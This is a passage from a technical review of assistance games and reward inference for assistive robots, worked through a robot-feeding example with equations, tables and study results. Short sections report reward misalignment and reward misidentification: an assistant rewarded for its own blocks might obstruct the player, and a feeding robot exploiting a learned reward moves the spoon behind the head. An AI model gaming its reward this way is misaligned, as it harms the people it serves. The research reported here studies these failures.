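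In a user study, Javdani and colleagues found that people finished tasks faster and with less input with their method than with a standard one, which predicts a goal and then blends the robot's motion with the person's. Opinions were mixed, because some people wanted more control. According to *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), the method later improved efficiency in a feeding task. Of this family of models, it has come closest to use in care, although it treats the person as having a fixed way of steering rather than as a player who teaches the robot.

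### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend the shortcut to two players, where it is exact only if the person can reveal their goal in a single action. In the block-building example, the person couldn't do this if the robot assumed they were ignoring it, and the same can be true of a meal.

Suppose the person chooses the first spoonful and the robot the second. One possible user wants soup both times. Another wants one spoonful of soup and one of rice, in either order. Each suitable spoonful earns 1 point and each unsuitable one loses 1. Let b be the probability the robot assigns to its user wanting soup twice.

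As with the blocks, if the person starts with soup, the robot's belief rises only to 2b / (1 + b). When b is below 1/3, that is too low for the robot to serve a second spoonful of soup. For example, if b starts at 0.2, the new belief is 0.33 and the robot serves rice. If the person starts with rice instead, the robot is certain that they want one of each and serves soup. Someone who wants soup twice therefore gets one wrong spoonful whichever food they start with.

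In general, suppose that k actions are equally good under the true goal and m under the other, and that the first set is contained in the second. A person who ignored the robot would take any action in the first set with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. By Bayes' rule, the highest belief that the person can produce is therefore

m b / (m b + k(1 − b))

In the meal example, k is 1 because only soup is a good start for someone who wants it twice, and m is 2 because either dish is a good start for someone who wants one of each. If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action.

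Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ceiling by changing the robot's model of the person. They start with the literal robot above and let it make occasional errors, with probabilities that follow the Boltzmann model. They then imagine a person who anticipates this robot. With b = 0.2 and β = 1, the literal robot serves a second spoonful of soup 34 per cent of the time after soup, and a second spoonful of rice 12 per cent of the time after rice. These are the expected totals for the imagined person:

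| | Start with soup | Start with rice |
|---|---|---|
| Wants soup twice | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Wants one of each | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants one of each now has a reason to start with rice, because the robot is less likely to misinterpret that choice. The final, pragmatic robot assumes the person will act this way, so if they start with soup, it infers that they want soup twice, however low a probability it assigned to that beforehand.

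This argument depends on the literal robot making errors. Without them, someone who wanted one of each would get 2 points whichever they started with, and soup would be ambiguous again. With β = 10, the advantage of starting with rice shrinks from 0.44 points to 0.0025, and the pragmatic robot has to assume that people reliably act on a difference that small. A real person might still follow the convention because it seems natural, but nobody has tested this method with people.

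Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough in games they call "action-separable". In these games, each goal has a distinct signalling action, and signalling doesn't reduce the pair's total below what they could have achieved if the robot had known the goal. Both conditions hold in the meal example, where either user can get the full 2 points. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm checks the conditions quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

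The mouth signals fail the check if they have no effect on the meal. A person who ignored the robot would then position their mouth at random, so the literal robot would learn nothing and the imagined person would have no reason to prefer one signal over another. The method can only amplify natural differences in behaviour, not invent a code. It also needs at least as many distinguishable actions as goals. Someone who can only turn their head left or right could therefore identify at most two goals in one step, yet people who can move least have the most to gain from being understood quickly. The published test was a simulation with two block structures, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a care robot.

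### Learning to help with more than 10^400 possible goals

The methods so far all need a list of goals that a computer can go through one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with too many possible goals for this. An assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Only the player can see the plan of the house, and there are over 10^400 possible plans. The player and the assistant both earn 1 point for every block that either places or removes correctly, and both lose 1 point for every mistake.

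The researchers trained a simulated player to imitate people, then used PPO, the algorithm used to train the feeding robots in Assistive Gym, to train an assistant to help it. The assistant could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when the plan was hidden.

The likely reason is noise in the return. If the assistant is 60 per cent sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, but loses a point 40 per cent of the time. The return also includes everything the simulated player does afterwards. PPO has to learn both what the house will look like and how to act on that prediction from this noisy return. Most of the assistant's early blocks are wrong, so PPO most easily learns to stop placing them.

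AssistanceZero separates the two problems. Its neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's own actions is,
- how much reward to expect from here on,
- how likely each type of block is in each cell of the finished house,
- what the player will probably do next.

The last two outputs let the assistant plan. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method with which the program AlphaZero plays chess and Go, to try out sequences of actions in its head. For each action, it draws a likely response from the player and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

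estimated reward = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × P(θ | history)

Training compares the network's predicted house with the real plan, cell by cell, which gives a much clearer signal than a change in the total score. This comparison is possible because the simulator has the plan, which the assistant doesn't need after training.

These are the results with the simulated player, on houses that were not in the training set:

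| Assistant | Player's actions | Built by the assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 203 | 0% | 71.6% |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7.2% | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% | 79.8% |

Turning off the tree search after training made no difference, so the search is useful mainly during training. AssistanceZero did not help without memory, as one would expect if it has to infer the plan from the player's past actions.

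The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which made the score less noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The designers introduced this reward misalignment on purpose, to make training easier. A feeding robot with a bonus for each spoonful it delivers would have a similar incentive to discourage people from feeding themselves.

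### Sixteen people and a simulated player

AssistanceZero finds a good response to one fixed model of the person rather than searching for the best pair of policies, so the model has to be realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people. Models trained only to maximise the reward built about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people built 25 per cent in the same time. Models that only imitated people were too slow. Training with a combination of the two approaches, which plans ahead but favours actions that a person would probably take, produced the best assistants. With this combined model as the player, AssistanceZero reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26 per cent of the house.

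*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses assistance games to decide when a conversational assistant should ask a question. It guards against overly favourable test results in another way, by having the assistant plan with one model of the user and simulating the benchmark's users with a different one. Such a test would reveal whether an assistant performs well only with the person it trained with.

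The stronger test is with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 participants each build the same house five times. The first time was practice. The other four times, they worked once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an experienced human player. The order of these four varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and no participant knew which assistant they had.

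On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

The study had only 16 participants and used a one-sided test, so it is better evidence that AssistanceZero helps than of how much it helps. The comparison with imitation is weaker still, because the imitation-trained assistant was trained first on simulated games and then on only nine games played by a human expert. The result is still encouraging, and this is one of the few tests of an assistance game with real people.

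The researchers gave each participant a plan, so the assistant had to discover the task, and everyone's reward counted blocks in the same way. But a feeding robot usually knows the task and has to discover how the person wants it done. The participants also didn't have to work out what they wanted, as a new user of a feeding robot might. Learning from corrections also requires making mistakes first. Removing a misplaced block takes one action, but a robot that hurts someone's gums with a spoon can't undo the injury.

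### Guarantees over many rounds

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee about how good its policy is. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide one for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the person has a preference θ, which can change from one round to the next, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. To measure what they lose while learning, the paper defines assistance regret:

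assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair is the one that would have received the most reward over the same sequence of preferences. The players' reward is compared with α times that pair's reward, so α = 1 means a comparison with the full amount. The main results use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

This number can be explained by thinking of the assistant's policy as a menu. Each signal gets the person one response, and a person who knows the menu picks the signal whose response they like best. Adding an item helps less when the menu already has more items. In the feeding example, adding Steady to a menu with only Slow raises the average reward by 0.37, but adding it to a menu with Slow and Fast raises it by only 0.07. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient algorithms for such problems can guarantee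 63 per cent of the best possible value.

The person and the assistant must also learn the same menu without a central planner. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve this by having the person change policy rarely and the assistant adapt quickly. Total regret over T rounds then grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4). If the players agree on a code beforehand, the person can communicate each new policy through a series of actions, and the bound on total regret grows as T^(1/2). Halving the bound on the average takes about 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it.

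If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The proof uses the classic problem of choosing a fixed number of sets from an overlapping collection to cover as many elements as possible. The sets become the assistant's responses, the elements become preferences, and a response earns 1 point if its set contains the person's preference. Deciding what each signal should mean is then the same as choosing the sets, and computer scientists already knew that, under the same conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best coverage.

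This hardness result concerns games with many signals, so it matters less for a feeding robot whose user can make only a few. If a person can make three distinguishable signals and the robot has 100 motions, there are only 100³, or a million, possible menus, and a computer can check them all, given how common each preference is.

The guarantee isn't very useful for feeding either. If A, B and C are equally common and rewards are divided by 10, the best pair earns 0.86 per spoonful, and the guarantee is 63 per cent of that, or 0.54. A robot that used Fast for everyone would earn 0.72 without learning anything. The T^(3/4) regret bound also includes factors for the number of actions. With three signals, three motions and a constant of 1 in the formula, it would be uninformative for the first billion spoonfuls. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and real learning could be much faster.

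Three assumptions are harder to meet in a home. The assistant observes the reward after each round, which the robot in a standard assistance game can't do, so the person would have to rate every spoonful. The person also has to run an optimisation algorithm. Finally, the guarantee applies only if the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do, but someone who has just had five spoonfuls of soup may want something else as a result. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, regret can grow in proportion to T. In some games with three signals and at least four possible preferences, the players lose at least a quarter of a point per round on average.

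### On a robot arm

Current work on physical arms keeps the belief about what the person wants and leaves out most of the game. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, have a language model look at a description of the scene and suggest goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate. The robot updates its belief in each goal from the person's joystick movements, and the arm then carries out a mixture:

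action = α × robot's action + (1 − α) × person's action

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the robot contributes. The language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes. If the person's movements don't fit any of them, the robot hands back full control. This is a practical answer to the problem of a prior that leaves someone out, since a goal that was missing at the start can still be added later.

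In a study, 12 participants spent less time steering the arm and were more satisfied than with existing methods. The goals describe what to do but not how gently to do it, and participants still had to correct the robot's fine movements.

Those fine movements are a serious obstacle. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that two leading general-purpose robot models, used without further training, succeeded in only 47 and 35 per cent of trials on a public benchmark. The models usually interpreted the task correctly but failed when the arm had to grasp, insert or release something. Assistron therefore lets the robot make the large movements and has the person help with a joystick just before the gripper closes or opens. The success rate was higher than with the robot alone, and the person's workload was lower than when steering throughout.

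In feeding, contact happens when the spoon enters the mouth, which is also when spills and force matter most to the person. A robot that has inferred the right weights still needs the physical skill to act on them. When Shankar and colleagues asked people with paralysis about their preferences, a researcher secretly operated the arm by remote control so that clumsy handling wouldn't affect the answers.

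## Inferring the human reward from behaviour

A robot can serve a person's own reward only if it learns that reward from the person's behaviour. The general method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that explains that behaviour. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed in 2000 to choose a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour earns more than every alternative by a margin. People who are sometimes careless don't meet that requirement, so most later methods assume only that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

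### How a demonstration changes the robot's belief

The standard version of this assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model. Let r(ξ; θ) be the value of option ξ to a person with parameter θ, and let O be the set of options they could have chosen. They choose ξ with probability

P(ξ | θ, O) = exp(β r(ξ; θ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′; θ))

where the sum covers every option ξ′ in O. As before, β measures how reliably the person chooses well, and the robot updates its belief in each θ by Bayes' rule.

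Suppose someone uses a joystick to demonstrate Steady to a robot that considers users A, B and C equally likely.

| User | Chance of choosing Steady, β = 1 | Robot's new belief | Chance of choosing Steady, β = 5 | Robot's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 28% | 0.7% | 1% |
| B | 29% | 31% | 3% | 4% |
| C | 39% | 41% | 63% | 95% |

With β = 1, the robot learns little, because a person that erratic might choose Steady anyway. It would need 11 demonstrations of Steady to become 95 per cent sure of C, whereas with β = 5 one is enough.

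The denominator matters because it accounts for the alternatives. Steady is C's best option, but B has a better one. A robot that ignored the denominator would still favour B, because Steady is worth 8.8 to B and only 8.3 to C.

Nobody knows a new user's β in advance. If C's true β is 1, C demonstrates Slow 29 per cent of the time. After one such demonstration, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns a 63 per cent probability to its user being A, and a robot that assumes β = 5 assigns 88 per cent. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested combinations of true and assumed values in small grid worlds, and found it better to underestimate a person's rationality slightly than to overestimate it. With few demonstrations, underestimating it even gave the best results. This is useful for a feeding robot, because its users can't give many demonstrations.

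### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A perfectly reliable person reveals surprisingly little. If someone always chooses Steady, the robot can conclude only that Steady is at least as good for them as Fast and Slow. With spill weight a and force weight b, this means

2a + b ≥ 1 and a + b ≤ 1

C's weights satisfy both conditions, but a spill weight of 0.9 with a force weight of 0 also satisfies them, as does a spill weight of 0.1 with a force weight of 0.85. Two people with these last two sets of weights could disagree about whether a new motion is better than Steady. If the motion scored 9.5 on the task with 2 units of spill and no force, it would be worth 7.7 to the person who minds spills, which is less than Steady, and 9.3 to the person who minds force, which is much more than Steady.

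Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow down the possibilities but leave more than one. Observing the person in several environments can narrow them further. For example, a robot that also watched the person eat toast, which doesn't spill, would learn about force separately from spilling.

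Oddly, a less reliable person can reveal more. With β = 1, C chooses Fast, Steady and Slow 32, 39 and 29 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model turns these frequencies into differences in value:

r(Steady) − r(Fast) = (1/β) × log(0.391 / 0.320) = 0.2

By the same calculation, Steady beats Slow by 0.3. Because the robot knows the task scores, it gets two equations, 2a + b = 1.2 and a + b = 0.7, and the only solution is C's true weights, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic experts from its theory because randomness in the expert's choices makes the reward identifiable.

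This precision depends on β, though. If the robot wrongly assumes that β is 5, it calculates differences of 0.04 and 0.06. It then gets a spill weight of 0.1 and a force weight of 0.84, and infers that C minds force far more than spills. Suppose it later acquires a motion that scores 9.5 with no spill and 2 units of force. The motion is worth 9.1 to C, but the robot values it at 7.82 and stays with Steady, so C loses 0.8 points.

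*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which is normally harmless. In the example, C's reward divided by five also fits the data. But a robot that fixes the task score's weight at 1 can't rescale the whole reward, so the error distorts the preference weights instead. Qin and colleagues' robot has the same weakness because it adds estimated preferences to a fixed task reward.

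### Values or irrationality

All of this assumes that people mostly choose what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a robot could learn without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The robot knows the person's policy exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) equals that policy.

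If a user always chooses Steady, all of these pairs fit:

- C's reward, with a planner that chooses the best option,
- the negative of C's reward, with a planner that chooses the worst option,
- a reward of zero, with a planner that chooses Steady whatever the reward is,
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.

Every reward fits the observed behaviour, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. A robot that accepted the negative of C's reward would use Slow, the motion that C likes least. More observations don't help, since the robot already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

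When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so a person's values and their opposite are about equally simple. Pairs with a zero reward, or a reward for whatever the person does, are also close to the simplest possible, because a short program can construct them from the person's policy.

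Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than these degenerate ones, because it must specify many biases in detail. The shortest description of someone's behaviour might instead be a description of their values and biases, which would make the realistic pair about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity wouldn't favour the realistic pair, and the argument about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

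The robot therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which connects behaviour to values and can't be derived from observation alone. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. It seems reasonable for choosing between three ways to deliver a spoonful, since people usually avoid what they dislike. IRL can still be useful at the table, but the theorem means that a robot can't check whether its assumption is right from the person's behaviour alone.

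### When the model of the person is wrong

Any simple assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour will be wrong in some respects. Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account would answer many of the main questions of psychology, so they ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. In their analysis, the robot assumes that one function turns rewards into policies, but the person follows another. The model is robust to that error if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

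Skalse and Abate's results, summarised in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), favour the Boltzmann model. It tolerates at least moderate errors, whereas the assumption that people behave optimally is very fragile. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Suppose a user values warm soup at 6 points and hot soup at 10, but discounts rewards by half for each step of waiting. They choose warm soup now over hot soup one step later, because the delay halves the hot soup's value to 5. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that hot soup is worth less than 6.7 points.

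In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew how a person was irrational with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality. One simulated person saw only a few steps ahead and went for a small nearby reward because they couldn't see the larger one. The robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the two rewards were about equally good. A robot that knew how far ahead the person could see would not have made this mistake.

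Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it is possible to construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This worst case requires a bias chosen to deceive the robot, which a person using an assistive robot is unlikely to have. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving that model is worthwhile.

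A person's choices can seem mistaken when the record lacks something the person could see. A user who refuses a spoonful because it is steaming looks erratic to a robot that can't measure temperature. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's choices look optimal. The size of that change can indicate how much is missing.

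People's choices also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people assume the person's policy is fixed. Someone who has just received a feeding robot may choose Fast for a few days before finding out they prefer Steady. A robot that gave equal weight to every choice would mistake early experiments for settled preferences.

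### Options the person didn't have

The set O in the Boltzmann formula is easy to get wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. If a robot assumes the shopper considered both packs, it infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

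The problem is more serious for people with limited movement. Suppose user A can't hold the joystick steadily enough to demonstrate Slow, so A demonstrates Steady, the better of the other two motions. With β = 5, a robot that assumes all three motions were possible assigns a 95 per cent probability to its user being C. It uses Steady, and A loses 1 point per spoonful. If the robot took into account that Slow was impossible to demonstrate, it would assign a 57 per cent probability to its user being A and choose Slow, A's favourite.

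Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds, where the best route avoided lava and didn't take too long. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the error happened to help. "Best option" in the table means the best one in either set.

| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set of options | Mean regret |
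|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than the real one | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger than the real one | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Larger than the real one | 0.228 |
| No | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't matter. The results in the top two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero when such swaps are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

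The last row is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. If a tremor left A able to demonstrate only Fast or something even rougher, A would choose Fast. The robot, comparing Fast with Steady and Slow, would almost rule out A and give B a probability of 81 per cent. It would then use Fast for A, the person who likes it least.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large set of options, which makes this worst case less likely. This helps less when the person often can't demonstrate the best option, because a larger set then still leads to regret. Their other suggestion, to check the set of options with the person, seems better for assistive robots, since an occupational therapist may already know which movements a client can make.

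### People who teach and people who don't

The standard Boltzmann model describes a person who acts for the immediate result, whereas the pragmatic robots used in some assistance games assume that people choose actions to inform them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, ask which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know which kind of person it has. Let H₀ be a literal person, who acts without trying to teach, and R₀ the robot that responds best to that person. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff that person and robot share, then

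U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three steps. R₁ is the best response to a teacher, so R₀ can't do better than R₁ with a teacher. By definition, a teacher does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person does, which gives the middle inequality. R₀ is the best response to a literal person, so R₁ can't do better than R₀ with a literal person. A pragmatic robot with a literal person therefore never does better than a literal robot with a teacher.

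The pragmatic robot may still be worth the risk if nearly everyone teaches and it does much better with teachers. A literal robot is also subject to the inference ceiling, the limit on how strongly one action can change its belief.

Milli and Dragan therefore turned to data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some of them knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's success. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. The literal robot was more accurate than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of these people better than the literal model did. In a simulation with this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per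 cent. That drop is too small to explain the result, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

A more accurate model of people may not fix this, because a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. Milli and Dragan show this with two possible rewards and three possible actions, one of which people with either reward sometimes take. In their data, that ambiguous action occurs three times, once from a person with the first reward and twice from people with the second. The better predictor treats the action as equally likely under both rewards, so the probability it gives to the three correct answers together is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. The worse predictor overestimates how often people with the second reward take the action, and the same calculation gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the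 comparison.) The overestimate helps because it partly corrects for the robot's initial belief that both rewards are equally likely, when two-thirds of the data come from people with the second.

### Features that only the person has

Even with a perfect model of how people choose, a robot can still infer the wrong reward if it describes the options differently from the person. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2024) calls this representation misalignment. A representation is the set of features that a person or robot uses to judge a situation. The person judges it by φ_H, computed from what they perceive (o_H), and the robot by φ_R, computed from its sensor readings (o_R).

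Suppose a user who is otherwise like B finds the soup too hot and chooses Slow because it gives each spoonful time to cool. The robot has features for spill and force but none for temperature. With β = 5, it assigns an 88 per cent probability to the user being A, because avoiding spills is the best explanation its features allow. When the meal is cold yoghurt, the robot still uses Slow, and the user gets a reward of 8 instead of the 9.5 that Fast would have given.

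Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well two representations match:

alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

The sum is over the possible sequences of states, and the matrix F approximates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. If temperature affects none of the robot's features, no choice of F can recover it and the error stays large. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises extra features because a robot with many irrelevant ones can mistake a coincidence for a preference. F has to be linear so that the robot can learn it from a small amount of human feedback.

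The measure defines the goal well but is hard to use as a test, because nobody can observe φ_H directly. After reviewing more than 100 papers, Bobu and colleagues conclude that better-structured representations align better but always require more human effort. For an assistive robot, designers and carers may have to provide that effort.

### Rewards that fit the data for the wrong reason

Having all the relevant features doesn't guarantee that the robot uses them correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) tested this on feeding and itch scratching in Assistive Gym. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons between pairs of trajectories, using the Boltzmann model with two options. A program that knew the true reward supplied the answers. Tien, He and colleagues then trained one robot on the learned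 reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward used the wrong measure of distance. Let y be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, so that y is negative behind it. The true reward favours a small absolute distance, |y|. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where y and |y| are equal, and the network learned to favour lower values of y instead. The robot could then score highly by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

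The failed policy scored 277 under the learned reward and the successful one only 124, so the robot failed because it did what its reward favoured, not because it was poorly trained. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar confusion in a video game where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

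The consequences were worse when the reward network couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4 per cent of trials. When the network could observe the food, the robot succeeded in 97.3 per cent. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent of trials even though the robot couldn't observe the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but hardly mattered for acting on it.

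More data and larger networks did not solve itch scratching. Adding an explicit feature for whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement helped a great deal. The network had failed to construct this feature from positions and forces, which supports Bobu and colleagues' case for structured features. Penalising the robot for leaving the region covered by the training data made its performance even worse. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a related penalty, but they used the true reward to tune it.

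Each of these results comes from a few training runs with simulated preferences, and the success rates would differ with real users, but the danger from a spoon behind the head doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Engineers would normally check accuracy on new comparisons, which did not reveal the error here. Training on a few comparisons that included a spoon behind the head might have prevented it.

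### Asking about a neglected feature

A person may also give a robot poor evidence about a feature they care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it.

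The mathematics shows why. Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate β_i for each feature, which measures how consistently the person attends to it:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + β_kθ_kφ_k(ξ))

The weight θ_i appears only in the product β_iθ_i. If that product is zero, the person may be indifferent (θ_i = 0) or inattentive (β_i = 0), and the demonstrations look the same in either case. Standard methods assume indifference, so the robot learns to ignore the laptop.

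Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people who care about something and attend to it tend to keep it within a narrow range. It works as follows:

1. A language model removes features that wouldn't matter to a typical person doing this task.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with simulations in which a demonstrator did or didn't attend to that feature, and finds the most probable set of neglected features.
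4. It says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on this.
5. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations, using a high β_i for a feature where the person was probably attending to it and a low one elsewhere.

Suppose that five demonstrated spoonfuls spill 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1 units and press with 0, 2, 1, 2 and 0 units of force. The variance is 0.3 for spills and 1 for force. If attentive people in the simulations kept both variances below 0.5, the robot would ask about force. The test can miss a neglected feature that happened not to vary. For instance, if the person always demonstrated with yoghurt, spills would stay near zero without any effort to avoid them.

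In simulations with a robot arm and ten initial demonstrations, the targeted questions generally recovered the true reward faster than questions about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real arm carrying a mug. Everyone knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. They gave demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after the robot had named the feature it was unsure about. The change in normalised reward after the new demonstrations was:

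| What happened before the demonstrations | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The person watched the robot | −0.016 |
| The robot named a feature | +0.021 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small, about 2 per cent of the range of possible scores if the scale is the same as in the simulations. It also depended on the weighting in step 5. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, the change after naming a feature was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The question may therefore help mainly because the robot learns what the person was attending to and can discount the rest of the demonstration. Without the question, the robot has no good reason to use this weighting.

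The study probably overstates how well the method works, since the robot always named the right feature and a real robot would sometimes name the wrong one. The question was also ambiguous. Some people took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others moved as far away as possible. Naming the feature didn't make the work feel easier. Five people preferred having the robot name the feature, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

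Few users of feeding robots could guide the robot's arm by hand, but many could answer a question in words. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all. For user B, who hardly minds force, a "no" would be enough.

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), the person chooses what to teach, and the robot reports what it has already understood. A yes-or-no question chosen by the robot yields at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick an example that rules out more than half. In simulation, teaching by someone with perfect knowledge of the robot's belief took about half as many rounds as letting the robot choose its own questions.

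That advantage shrinks when several people teach the same robot, because each may repeat what another has already taught. This could easily happen when a rota of carers teaches a feeding robot. In a study by Mirenzi and Admoni with 101 people and a simulated second teacher, the robot learned the reward best when it chose statements to correct the teacher's mistaken beliefs about what the robot knew. But when the researchers counted only the improvement from the participants' own teaching, these statements were no better than a plain summary of the robot's belief.

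### The designer's reward as evidence

Before any user sits down to eat, the robot already has a reward from its designer. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that the robot treat this stated reward as evidence about the true one instead of taking it literally. Designers usually write a reward and check that it produces good behaviour in the situations they test. So if r* is the true reward, a stated reward r̃ is more likely the better its behaviour scores under r* in those situations:

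P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β × expected r* of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the tests)

This is the Boltzmann model again, with the designer as the person and possible rewards as the options. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about r*.

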